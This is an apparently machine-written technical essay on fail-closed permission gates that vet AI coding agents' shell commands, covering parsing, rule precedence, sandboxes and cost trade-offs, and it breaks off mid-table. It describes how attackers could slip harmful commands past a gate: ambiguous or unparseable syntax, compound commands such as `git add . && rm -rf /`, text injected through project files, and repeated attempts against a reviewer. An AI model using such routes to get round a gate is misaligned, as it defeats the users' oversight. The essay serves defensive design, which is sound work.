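# Fail-closed permission gates for the shell commands of AI agents

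## How a permission gate handles an agent's shell command

An AI agent is a language model and a program that calls the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex search a software project, edit its files and run its tests. They do much of this through shell commands, the lines of text a person would type into a terminal. A permission gate is code that checks each command before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: "allow" runs the command immediately, "ask" holds it until someone approves it, and "deny" blocks it.

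Most commands are easy for the gate to check. For example, it can recognise `git status`, which lists the files that have changed in a project, from its two words. But some commands are malformed, some aren't fully determined until they run, and sometimes the check itself crashes. A gate fails closed if it withholds automatic permission in such cases, and fails open if it lets the command run. These cases arise from the way a shell turns text into running programs.

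### The agent loop

A language model can only write text. The program around it, called a harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

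In an example from Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a user wants the failing tests in one file fixed. The model calls the shell to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, and gets back three failures. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, runs `npm test` again and reports that everything passes. This session is short, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, as Bolin notes, so code has to make most of the permission decisions.

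A tool call is data, and nothing has run on the machine when the model produces it. In Bolin's example, the call consists of the tool's name (`shell`), a record with the command (`cat README.md`) and the directory to run it in, and an identifier that links the later output to the call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and the gate sits between the request and its execution. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

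The shell can start any program on the machine, while an agent's other tools each do one kind of thing, such as reading files, editing them or fetching web pages. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command the user could, including build tools, package managers and scripts. The research agent mini-SWE-agent, examined in *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), has about 100 lines of code and no tool except a Bash shell, yet it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on a benchmark of real software issues. Shell commands are also harder to undo. *Sema Code* (2026), which describes another agent system, treats file edits as reversible within a session and shell commands as possibly irreversible, so it gives them separate permission rules.

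### From one string to two running programs

Suppose the model requests `git status && npm test`. The harness receives a string of 22 characters. If the gate lets it through, the harness hands the string to a shell. The command tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does so with `/bin/sh -c`, which starts a fresh shell and gives it the string as its program, so that pipes and other shell features work. The shell then reads the string from the beginning. The Open Group (2024), in the POSIX standard for shells, and GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, give nearly the same sequence of steps:

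1. The shell breaks the string into tokens, which are words and operators. Here it finds four words (`git`, `status`, `npm`, `test`) and one operator (`&&`).
2. It parses the tokens into commands. The result is two simple commands with `&&` between them. Under the rule in GNU's *3.2.4 Lists of Commands*, the second runs only if the first returns an exit status of zero, which signals success.
3. It expands the words of the first command, replacing variables, wildcards and substitutions by their values. `git status` contains none of these, so the words stay as they are.
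4. It carries out any redirections, such as sending output to a file. This command has none.
5. It takes the first word left after expansion as the command name and the rest as arguments, the rule in GNU's *Bash Reference Manual*. It then looks for a shell function of that name, then for a command built into the shell, then for an executable file in the directories that the variable `PATH` lists, in the order that GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution* lays down. It starts `git` with the argument list `["git", "status"]`.
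6. It waits for `git` to finish. If the exit status is zero, it repeats steps 3 to 5 for the second command and starts `npm` with `["npm", "test"]`.

Neither program ever receives the original string. Each gets a list of separate arguments.

In this example the words in the string match the arguments the programs receive, but often they differ. The command `wc -l src/*.py`, which counts lines of code, contains three words, but the shell replaces the last one with the names of all matching files, so `wc` may start with forty arguments. In `echo "Built on $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` during step 3, before `echo` starts, and inserts its output into the text, so expansion can itself start programs. The gate must also account for quoting. In `git commit -m "fix lint && tests"`, the `&&` is part of the commit message, and a gate that split the string at every `&&` would look up a rule for a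 command called `tests"`.

The gate reads the command string before the shell does, and in effect predicts what the shell will do with it. Joshi lists "two readers" among six causes of failure in harnesses, gives the checker and the shell as one example, and suggests feeding both the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

The gate's prediction can be wrong because its parser follows slightly different rules from the shell's. Even when the rules agree, the prediction can be wrong if something changes before the command runs, such as a new file appearing that matches a wildcard or a variable taking another value. Such changes are quite normal, since earlier commands in the same program can cause them. Under The Open Group's standard, a shell running a multi-line program executes each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens.

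### Rules, precedence and compound commands

A gate decides how to handle a command by checking it against rules, which in the simplest case are two lists. The gate in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* lets thirteen read-only commands, including `git status` and `ls`, run without approval, denies six destructive ones by default, and requires approval for everything else. The names of the verdicts vary. OpenAI uses allow, prompt and forbidden, while *Sema Code* defines the gate as a function P: O × C → {allow, deny, request}, where O is the set of possible operations and C is the session context.

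Users can usually add their own rules, and most rules describe the start of a command, where the program's name and subcommand normally appear. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex, a pattern is a list of words that must match the first words of the command's argument list. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change on the code-hosting site GitHub, with any further options after it. It does not cover `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option separates `pr` from `view`. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code compare text, with `*` standing for any characters, so a single space can change what a rule covers. For example, `ls *` covers `ls src` but not the unrelated program `lsof`, while `ls*` covers both.

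When several rules match the same command, both makers' tools apply the strictest. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule for `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, therefore overrides an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`.

All this works for a single command, but matching only the start of a compound command would be dangerous. In OpenAI's example, `git add . && rm -rf /`, the first half marks files for the next commit and the second half is a command to delete everything on the disk. Because the string begins with `git add`, a gate that compared the whole string with a rule allowing `git add` would let both halves run.

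Codex parses the script first. If it consists only of plain words with `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|` between the commands, Codex splits it into `["git", "add", "."]` and `["rm", "-rf", "/"]` and checks each part against the rules. The strictest verdict then holds for the whole. With the verdicts in the order allow < ask < deny, and V(c) as the verdict on a single command c, the rule is

V(c₁ && c₂ && … && cₙ) = max(V(c₁), V(c₂), …, V(cₙ)).

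The gate treats the other operators the same way. A command after `||` runs only if the one before it fails, but the gate still has to check it, because the gate decides before the first command has returned an exit status.

Claude Code checks each command in `git status && npm test` separately. `git status` belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands and needs no approval. `npm test` needs approval unless a rule already covers it, so without such a rule Claude Code holds the whole string until the user approves. If the user approves and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, which applies to later uses of `npm test` whatever comes before the `&&`.

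Even after the gate splits a command, the text may not directly show what the command does. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests with a time limit, but its first word is `timeout`. Claude Code strips a fixed list of such wrappers before it matches commands against its rules. An allow rule that misses a command it should cover causes an unnecessary question, but a deny rule that does so may let a forbidden command run. Joshi concludes that a gate needs two separate readings of a command, an exact one for approving it and a broad one for refusing it.

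Claude Code partly follows this approach. When matching a command, its allow rules don't skip an unfamiliar variable assignment at the start, but its deny rules skip any assignment there. It automatically allows a compound command only if every part qualifies, but denies the command if any part matches a deny rule, even inside a loop or a substitution. However, Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the way the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

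### The gate and the sandbox

Anthropic points to the sandbox as a real boundary. The sandbox is a set of operating system limits on the files and network a running command can reach. According to UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, the sandbox determines what the agent can access, and the approval rules determine when it must ask. The gate checks a request once, before any process exists, while the sandbox applies to the process for as long as it runs and to any further process it starts.

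When an agent runs `npm test`, for example, the gate checks only those two words. `npm` then runs whatever test script the project's configuration file names, and that script may start dozens of other programs that don't pass through the gate. A sandbox confines them all. By default, Codex's sandbox turns network access off and typically limits the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. Codex asks before it runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

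In Codex, an allow rule lets the matching command run outside the sandbox without asking the user for approval, so a careless rule removes both protections. According to the UT Austin slides, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the permission rules are the only layer of protection until the user turns it on.

A sandbox cannot replace the gate, however. As Joshi observes, its profile matches paths and operations and has no access to intent. To the operating system, deleting a temporary file in the project directory is the same operation as deleting a day's unsaved work there. Only the gate or the person who answers its request could tell them apart before the deletion.

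### False allows and false blocks

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false allow lets a harmful or unauthorised command run. A false block refuses a harmless, authorised command or holds it for approval, though an approval request is usually less disruptive than a refusal.

| | The gate lets the command run | The gate asks or denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless and authorised** | Correct: the tests run without a question | False block: a routine `npm test` has to wait, or never runs |
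| **Harmful or unauthorised** | False allow: `git add . && rm -rf /` runs because a rule covers `git add` | Correct: the command waits for a person, or the gate refuses it |

The definition includes authorisation because the text of a command is not enough to determine whether it does harm. For example, `git push` publishes a programmer's work, which is a problem only if the programmer did not want it published. The lower right cell is also less safe than it looks, because an ask verdict passes the decision to a person, who may approve a harmful command by mistake.

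A gate that reads commands more accurately can reduce both errors. Where it cannot get an accurate reading, it can only trade one error for the other, and that is its position with an unclear command, meaning any command whose relevant content the gate cannot determine. There are four kinds:

- Unparseable commands, which the gate's parser cannot turn completely into a structure. `npm test &&`, with nothing after the operator, is one.
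- Commands that the shell builds while it runs them. In `$EDITOR notes.txt` the program is whatever the variable `EDITOR` holds at that moment.
- Empty commands, and commands for which the check crashes or runs out of time and so returns no answer.
- Commands that name their program plainly and parse without difficulty, but whose effect depends on files or settings the gate does not read. `npm test` is one of these.

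## What fail-closed means and the argument for it

Computer security had a rule for uncertain cases long before coding agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Nobody has access until the system finds a condition that grants it. The designer therefore has to justify giving a user access instead of anticipating every reason to refuse it.

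Their argument for the principle is mostly about what happens when designers and programmers make mistakes. Designers of a large system will think too little about some of its parts, and denying access to those parts by default is safer. An error in code that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and people notice that quickly. An error in code that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

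A fail-closed permission gate lets a command run only if the gate has found a reason to allow it. It would allow `git status`, for example, but not `$EDITOR notes.txt`. Saltzer and Schroeder treat their principles, including fail-safe defaults, as warnings rather than absolute rules, so applying this principle to shell commands needs its own argument.

### Three defaults

The designer of a gate has to choose a default for three situations, and the word "fail-closed" often covers all of them:

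- No rule names the command. The gate can read `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, but has no rule for it.
- The gate cannot tell what the command does, as with `$EDITOR notes.txt`.
- The check itself fails, because it crashes, runs out of time or cannot reach a server it depends on.

A gate can fail closed in one of these situations and fail open in another. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate for agents that start jobs on supercomputers. The gate refuses any launch it cannot parse. But its policy consists of lists, such as the programs an agent may start, and if a site omits a list, the gate does not restrict what that list would cover. A list that is present but empty allows nothing, so deleting the last entry of a list has the opposite effect of deleting the whole list.

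In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code requires approval for commands that match no rule and for commands it can't fully analyse, even if an allow rule covers part of them. Users can also add their own checks, called hooks, which run before a tool call. By default, a hook that crashes doesn't stop the command. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation, exit code 2 blocks the command, and after any other error code Claude Code shows the error and continues. Newer versions let the user choose to block the command instead. The agent system in *KAIJU* (2026) denies an action if it can't reach the external service that approves actions.

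The default can also depend on what the check is for. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a policy service that can't record its decision blocks the call if its role is to enforce. If its role is to observe, it only has to account for the call.

A system's own label isn't a reliable guide to its defaults. The Rust library koda-core, in *bash_safety.rs*, classifies shell commands as read-only, local changes or destructive. Read-only commands run at once, and the other two kinds need approval. The library treats text that its tokeniser can't split as a local change. The developers' comments call this "fail-open", but the user still has to approve the command, so it fails closed in the ordinary sense.

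### The exact rule

A reading of a command is a complete account of what the shell would run: which programs, with which arguments, writing to which files. Some commands have only one reading. Others have several, and the gate can't determine which is correct. Let R(s, K) be the set of readings of the string s that are consistent with K, everything the gate knows. A fail-closed gate may allow s only if

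V(r) = allow for every reading r in R(s, K),

where V(r) is the verdict that the rules would give to the reading r on its own.

A fail-closed gate can allow a command with many possible readings if the rules permit all of them. Which files `wc -l src/*.py` reads depends on what is in the directory, but it always counts lines in files under `src`. If the rules permit that, the gate can allow the command without looking at the directory. `$EDITOR notes.txt` could run any program on the machine, and the rules don't permit all of those, so the gate doesn't allow it.

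When a parser fails completely, it has ruled nothing out, so R contains every possible command. Programmers can easily write a gate that treats R as empty instead. A parser that fails may return an empty list of commands, and in most programming languages, a check that every item in a list is allowed returns true when the list is empty.

The rule determines when a gate may allow a command, but not whether it should otherwise ask or deny. A gate that took the strictest verdict over all possible readings of a command, as gates do over the parts of a compound command, would deny too much. For example, it would always deny `$EDITOR notes.txt`, because `$EDITOR` could name a forbidden program.

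*Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) draws a similar distinction for incomplete databases, which it treats as sets of possible worlds. A record is certain if it appears in all of them and possible if it appears in at least one. A fail-closed gate lets a command run only if it is certainly permitted, not just possibly.

*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) builds the same idea into a language for access policies. Suppose company A lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor, B. A simple system refuses an employee whose request lists both jobs, but lets her read the file if she can leave out her job at B. Earlier systems treated missing information as an accident, such as a network failure, and tried to reach a decision anyway. Crampton and Morisset assume that the requester may have withheld it on purpose. When the request doesn't show whether a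 rule applies, their system works out the decisions for both cases and allows the request only if every decision is "allow".

The paper proves that, with some restrictions on how the rules are written, any request the system allows when information is missing is one it would also allow with complete information. The equivalent for a gate is that the unclear version of a command never gets a more permissive verdict than the clear version.

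No gate can list every possible reading of every shell command, so practical designs handle only commands whose meaning they can determine. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) presents ShellPlan, a gate that compiles a strict subset of Bash into a plan and refers everything else to the developer. ShellPlan runs the plan itself and never passes the command string to a shell, so no second program interprets the string differently.

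### Why "unknown" needs its own verdict

A gate can follow this rule only if its code has a way to represent not knowing. OpenAI's *codex_execpolicy* (2025), an early library for checking commands in Codex, had four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| safe | The command can run | `ls -l foo`, which lists a file |
| match | A rule covers the command, but the calling program should decide, based on the files it will write | `cp src1 src2 dest`, which copies two files |
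| forbidden | The command must not run | `applied deploy`, which an example rule bans as an infrastructure risk |
| unverified | The library cannot determine whether the command is safe, so the user decides | `cp foo`, which does not fit the rule for `cp` |

The library doesn't return a simple yes or no because safety can depend on things outside the command. Whether `cp foo bar` is safe depends on the directory it runs in and the paths the two file names resolve to.

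Suppose the library had only two categories, safe and forbidden. If it counted unverified commands as safe, it would fail open. If it counted them as forbidden, it would treat a harmless command that nobody had written a rule for the same as `applied deploy`, which should never run. Users would repeatedly have good reason to override refusals, and any override that allowed the harmless command would also allow `applied deploy`.

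Access-control standards also distinguish a missing rule from a failed evaluation. In a draft standard from the standards body OASIS, the possible decisions are Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) describes the last two as marking a "gap" or a "doubt" in the policy, and notes that XACML 3.0, a standard policy language, has six values, three of them kinds of Indeterminate. According to *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017), an Indeterminate caused by an error represents the set of decisions that would have been possible without the error. Crampton and Morisset's system collects the same set.

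In November 2025 OpenAI moved the four-verdict library to a legacy folder. Its replacement, *codex-execpolicy* (2025), has only the verdicts allow, prompt and forbidden. When no rule matches, the current version leaves the decision out of its result, so the program that calls it has to treat a missing decision as unknown. This is easy to get wrong, because a rule that omits its decision defaults to allow.

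### The argument for failing closed

The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Some commands do harm that nobody can undo, while a question costs seconds.
2. A gate's failure to understand a command is no evidence that the command is safe.
3. Anyone who can influence the agent can get it to write a command in an unclear form.
4. People notice wrong refusals, and often don't notice wrong permissions.

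If all four hold, a gate that can't read a command should withhold permission. Each of them is open to dispute.

The harm from wrongly permitting a command has no fixed upper limit. In Metere's setting, a single launch can commit thousands of hours of supercomputer time. Some safety devices fail open for good reason, since a fire door that locks when the power fails can kill the people behind it. In both cases, the designer chooses the failure that people can recover from. A developer can usually run a held command a minute later, but someone trapped in a fire can't wait to try the door again. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses the emergency exit to illustrate fail-safe defaults, since outsiders can't enter through it and insiders may use it only in an emergency. A few shell commands also can't wait, such as one that stops a runaway process before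 it fills the disk. People can often identify these in advance and write allow rules for them, so the default can stay closed.

Lost work is the more serious objection, because it arises every day. In Li's tests with ten models, agents finished 74 of 100 harmless tasks behind ShellPlan and 93 without a gate. Most of the losses were among smaller models, and the six frontier models finished all 36 of their standard development tasks. The amount of lost work therefore seems to depend a lot on whether the agent can put its command in a form the gate can read. It also depends on how the gate responds, since a refusal may end the work, while a question merely delays it if someone answers.

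A reasonable objection to the premise about understanding is that most commands a gate can't interpret are probably harmless. Agents use loops, substitutions and variables for convenience, so a gate that blocks all of them will mostly block legitimate work. But the fact that most such commands are harmless doesn't show that a particular one is, whereas the gate permits a clear command because it has determined what that command does. As a compromise, the gate in *CARE* (2026) denies an unparseable command by default only if it contains a high-risk word. This helps only if harmful commands contain such words.

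An average is also a poor guide when someone is trying to exploit the gate. Coding agents read project files, build logs and issue reports that strangers may have written. Li notes that text in these can steer the commands an agent proposes, and counts 171 public security advisories about approval checks in sixteen months. An attacker who knows that a gate lets unclear commands through will try to get the agent to write one. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) gives a small example of the same problem. Its example policy refuses a person with French and Austrian citizenship but allows the same person if the Austrian citizenship isn't mentioned. Metere accordingly treats everything the agent requests as untrusted text.

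By contrast, koda-core's developers describe the model in their comments as semi-trusted rather than adversarial, and treat sorting commands as a matter of user experience, not a security boundary. On this view, the gate saves people from having to approve commands like `ls`, and the sandbox provides the protection. That is sound where the sandbox contains every command, whatever the gate decides. Anthropic partly accepts this view too, since Claude Code can skip the approval prompt for commands it can't analyse when they run in its sandbox.

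But in Codex the sandbox depends on the gate, because commands that match an allow rule run outside it. Li ran 55 test commands in Codex's read-only sandbox that could write files or start other programs, and none of them changed a file. With allow rules for ordinary inspection tools, 39 of the 55 would run with no sandbox, so the gate is part of the protection. koda-core itself asks for approval when it can't parse text, so even its developers have not used this view to justify allowing such text by default.

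Saltzer and Schroeder's point about noticing mistakes applies only partly to agents. The model often finds another way after a refusal, so the user may never notice a needless one. When users do see refusals, some will respond with a very broad allow rule. Even so, a gate can log each refusal for someone to review later. Metere's gate has a mode that records its decisions but blocks nothing, so a site can count needless refusals before the gate starts blocking commands. Wrong permissions are much harder to count because they look the same in the log as right ones.

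### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask about an unclear command or simply allow it can be treated as a matter of expected cost. Let p be the chance that the command does harm, L the loss if it does, q the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful command, and c the cost of asking. If the gate allows the command, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the cost is c for the question plus p(1 − q)L for harm that the reviewer misses. Asking is cheaper when

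c + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to p·q·L > c.

Suppose that one unclear command in a thousand does harm (p = 0.001), the reviewer catches nine in ten of these (q = 0.9), each harmful command that runs loses ten hours of work (L = 36,000 seconds), and a question takes 15 seconds (c = 15). Asking then saves an expected p·q·L = 0.001 × 0.9 × 36,000 = 32.4 seconds per command, about twice the time the question takes. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. With the same q, L and c, asking saves more time than it takes as long as more than about one unclear command in 2,160 is harmful.

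The result can easily go the other way. If the reviewer catches only four harmful commands in ten, p·q·L falls to 14.4 and asking is no longer worthwhile. q also tends to fall as the number of prompts grows. If a sandbox limits the damage to one hour's work, p·q·L is only 3.24. In an unattended run nobody can answer, so asking has the same effect as refusing, and c becomes the value of the work that stops.

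*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes the same comparison for a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The choice depends on the robot's own accuracy, not that of the best possible system. Likewise, p is the chance of harm given what this particular gate can read, so a better parser can reduce the number of questions even if the agent's commands stay the same.

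The threshold also depends on how burdensome it is to ask. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent that lacks some information should ask at once if the fee for a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. High stakes, however, favor asking. With the penalties in *CATWAY* (2026), a robot should carry out an instruction without asking only if the instruction is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as unsafe, even when there are no other doubts.

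### When an adversary chooses the command

The condition p·q·L > c treats p as a fixed property of the commands an agent writes, but an attacker can change it. Suppose that one unclear command in 10,000 does harm by accident. Then p·q·L is 3.24 seconds, and the gate should allow unclear commands without asking. Once it does, attackers can easily get harmful commands past it by making them unclear, which raises p. If attackers are behind one in a thousand unclear commands, p is about 0.0011 and p·q·L is about 35.6 seconds, so the gate should go back to asking.

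The attacker can also raise L by choosing the most damaging command available, and lower q by making that command look harmless to the reviewer. Averages from ordinary sessions are little help against such an attacker. The designer needs a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker chooses, like Crampton and Morisset's result about missing information.

Denying every unclear command gives that guarantee for unclear commands. Asking a reviewer gives only part of it, because the attacker can try more than once. If the reviewer independently catches each harmful request with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the reviewer ends the session at the first harmful request they catch, the chance falls to 10%, because the attacker succeeds only if the first request gets through.

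## Commands the gate cannot parse

Parsing a shell command turns its string of characters into a tree. The whole string is at the top, the separate commands and the operators between them are below it, and the words of each command are at the bottom. A gate needs this tree because its rules are about programs and arguments.

The gate can detect most kinds of parse failure and withhold permission. The exception is when the parser misreads a command without reporting an error.

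### How a parse fails

The simplest failure is a syntax error, such as the unclosed quotation mark in `echo 'hello`. Letting such text through can be unsafe, even though the shell will also reject the error. A shell runs each complete command of a multi-line program before it reads the next, so an error on the fifth line doesn't stop the first four from running.

Other commands are valid, but the gate's parser doesn't support their syntax. safe-chains, a Rust program that automatically approves safe Bash commands for coding agents, can parse loops and `if` statements but not `case`, which chooses between branches by comparing a value with patterns. Some scripts use `case` often. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) counted 6,227 uses in the scripts that install, upgrade and remove packages on Debian Linux.

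Some parsers return a tree even when they can't parse all of the text. Codex uses tree-sitter, a parsing library for tools such as text editors, where code is incomplete most of the time. Tree-sitter marks the parts it can't parse as errors and builds a tree from the rest. If a gate collects commands from this tree without looking for error marks, it checks only the parts that were parsed, while the shell may run the entire text.

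A tolerant parser can also hide malformed input from the gate. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a 2026 draft for permission checks in the company's Copilot SDK, requires the parser to accept unbalanced quotes without raising an error. The parser's functions return text segments or command names and have no way to report that the input was malformed. For `echo 'hello`, the result is `echo`, the same as for `echo 'hello'`. The specification also requires the program that calls the parser to deny unparseable input, but the caller can't recognise such input from a list of names alone and would need a separate check.

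A parser also needs limits on time and length, since the agent waits while the gate works and the text may come from an attacker. Ordinary scripts are unlikely to reach a sensible time limit. The parser that Jeannerod and colleagues built averaged 12 milliseconds per script and took at most 100, on a script of 1,121 lines. Anthropic says that Claude Code always requires approval for commands of more than 10,000 characters because they are longer than its analysis parses. A gate that parsed only the first 10,000 characters and ignored the rest would fail open.

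All these failures can leave something for the gate's code to check, such as an error mark or an exceeded limit. A misreading doesn't, because the parser returns a complete tree with no errors even though the shell interprets the text differently. In the notation of the exact rule, an unfinished parse leaves many readings in R(s, K), so the gate withholds permission unless the rules allow them all. After a misreading, R(s, K) contains only the wrong reading, and if the rules allow it, the gate allows the command without applying its fail-closed default.

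Joshi describes a gate whose reader split commands into words differently from the shell, so it could misidentify another command as a harmless one. The reader was originally meant only to find a command's name, but the harness later used it for approvals.

A disagreement between the gate's parser and the shell does no harm if the shell is stricter. One test in safe-chains checks that the gate approves a loop with an empty body, which Bash rejects as a syntax error.

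### Why shell text is hard to parse

For most programming languages, parsing has two stages. A lexer cuts the text into tokens using fixed patterns, and a parser then builds the tree from the tokens. Jeannerod and colleagues, who wanted to verify Debian's scripts without running them, found that the shell language doesn't fit this design, for several reasons:

- Quotation marks don't separate words. Most languages would cut `V='a'"b"c` into five tokens, but to the shell it is a single word. Quotes and substitutions can also contain each other, so the lexer has to keep track of how deep it is.
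- The meaning of a word depends on its position. At the start of a command, `for` begins a loop, but in `ls for` it is the name of a file. Similarly, `CC=gcc make` sets a variable before `make` starts, while `make CC=gcc` passes `make` an argument. The lexer therefore needs information from the parser, which in the usual design runs after it.
- A line break has four possible meanings, depending on what surrounds it.
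- A here-document, which is a block of text inside a script that a program receives as input, follows different rules until an end marker that the script's author chose.

A careful programmer can solve all of these, but aliases are harder. An alias is a name that the shell replaces with other text before it parses a command. The following script is a variant of the paper's example:

```
if ./check; then alias show="echo"; else alias show=""; fi
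show for f in a b; do wc -l $f; done
```

If the program `./check` succeeds, `show` becomes `echo`, and `for` is a word to print. If it fails, `show` disappears and `for` begins a loop. To parse the second line without running the first, a parser would have to predict whether an arbitrary program will succeed, which no algorithm can do for every program. The paper concludes that lexical analysis of unrestricted shell scripts is undecidable. It becomes decidable if scripts define aliases only at the top level, outside loops and conditionals.

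By default, Bash doesn't expand aliases in a command passed through `-c`, so this problem should be rare there. But earlier commands can change the meaning of later ones in other ways. A new value for `PATH` can change which program a name refers to, and a new value for `IFS` changes where the shell splits expanded text into words. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for permission to run a command that sets either variable, even if the rest only reads files.

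The undecidability result seems to matter little for ordinary scripts. Jeannerod and colleagues parsed 31,484 of the 31,521 Debian scripts, or 99.88%. Only two of the scripts used `alias`, both at the top level. Oils (2019), a project developing a new Unix shell, similarly concludes that parsing Bash is undecidable in general, but that a program can parse almost all of it without running anything. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) presents the Debian parser as a finished tool and describes its coverage as a well-defined and realistic subset of the POSIX shell language.

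That success rate may not carry over to a gate. People wrote the Debian scripts for one purpose, and agents may write commands differently. The study also excluded 296 Bash scripts as out of scope. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) notes that each shell typically adds its own variants and extensions to the POSIX core. A parser that follows the standard can therefore misread text that Bash or Zsh will run.

Writing a parser by hand is also a lot of work. Jeannerod and colleagues count about 5,000 lines of C code in Bash that handle peculiarities its grammar file doesn't cover. Their own parser needed about 250 lines, although it is written in a more compact language and covers fewer features. They copied the grammar rules from the POSIX standard unchanged so that the parser would recognise the same language. A gate that splits commands with a few text patterns has no such safeguard and probably misreads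 some commands.

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a shell script without running it. Responding to a proposal to analyse scripts just in time, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that shell scripts can be analysed in advance, as programs in other mainstream languages are. Existing tools offer limited guarantees. ABash, an analyser that *ShellFuzzer* describes, has found bugs in real Bash scripts but isn't guaranteed to find them all. That is acceptable in a tool for finding bugs, but a gate must accurately interpret every command it allows, though it can ask about any it can't interpret.

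### Listing dangerous constructs or understood ones

A designer can draw the line between the commands a gate interprets and the ones it escalates in two ways.

One approach is to list dangerous constructs, such as command substitution. The gate scans the command for them and requests approval if it finds one. Otherwise, it treats the command as parseable and applies the usual rules.

The other approach is to list the constructs that the gate understands. The gate parses the command into a tree, checks the tree for errors and then goes through every node. If it finds a kind of node that isn't on the list, it stops and escalates. It extracts the programs and arguments and applies the rules only if every node is of a listed kind.

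The designs differ in how they handle syntax the designer overlooked. In Bash, `diff <(sort a.txt) <(sort b.txt)` sorts two files and compares the results. The notation `<(…)` runs a command and gives its output to `diff` as if it were a file. If the designer never considered this notation, a gate with a list of dangerous constructs checks only the harmless `diff` and allows the whole command, so both `sort` commands run unchecked. A gate with a list of understood constructs asks for approval because the notation is not on its list.

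Both `sort` commands are harmless here, so the approval request is a false block. But users notice this kind of mistake, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, whereas they would probably not notice the other gate's two unchecked commands. Joshi describes the same trade-off for new shell syntax. A gate that uses a list of unsafe syntax allows new syntax by default, while a gate that uses a small grammar of permitted forms asks the user about it, and so makes more approval requests.

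Codex uses a short list of understood constructs, consisting of the plain words and four operators that OpenAI documents. Suppose a user has allow rules for `git log` and `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and the agent requests three scripts.

1. `git log --oneline -5 && cargo test` contains only plain words and a permitted operator. Codex splits it into `["git", "log", "--oneline", "-5"]` and `["cargo", "test"]`. The rules allow both, so the script runs.
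2. `cargo test > results.txt` saves the test results in a file. Redirection isn't on the list, so Codex doesn't split the script. It treats the whole script as one command, `["bash", "-lc", "cargo test > results.txt"]`. The first word is now `bash`, so the rule for `cargo test` doesn't match.
3. `for n in 1 2 3; do cargo test; done` runs the tests three times, perhaps to catch one that fails only occasionally. The rules would allow each run by itself, but a loop isn't on the list. Codex again treats the script as a single `bash` command, and neither rule matches.

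These rules therefore give the second and third scripts no permission to run outside the sandbox. The user's sandbox and approval settings determine what happens next.

A longer list avoids some of these false blocks. safe-chains checks the parts of a loop separately and combines the results, so it approves a loop that prints numbers and denies one that deletes files. For an `if` statement, it checks every condition and every branch, because any branch could run.

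The text of many loops even includes the values they loop over. Jeannerod and colleagues found that nearly three in five of the 3,564 `for` loops in the Debian scripts loop over a fixed list, so a program could unroll them into a plain chain of commands.

Each addition to the grammar a gate accepts brings its own problems. A gate that accepts redirects, for example, must also decide which files the agent may write. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a redirect's target against the user's file rules. If the command changes directory first, the same file name may refer to a different file, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks the user when it can't determine the directory. The exception is `/dev/null`, which discards anything written to it and is the same in every directory.

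Joshi warns that asking about every redirect is noisy and trains people to click yes. Joshi's alternative is to let through only redirects to the null device and copies of one output stream to another. That would allow `cargo test 2>/dev/null`, which hides error messages, but not the second script above. This is a sensible first extension for a designer who starts with a short list, since neither form writes to a named file.

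### What tools do with text they cannot parse

Once the gate has recognised that it can't read a command, the outcome depends on its fallback. Four tools document theirs:

| Tool | Response | Fails closed if |
|---|---|---|
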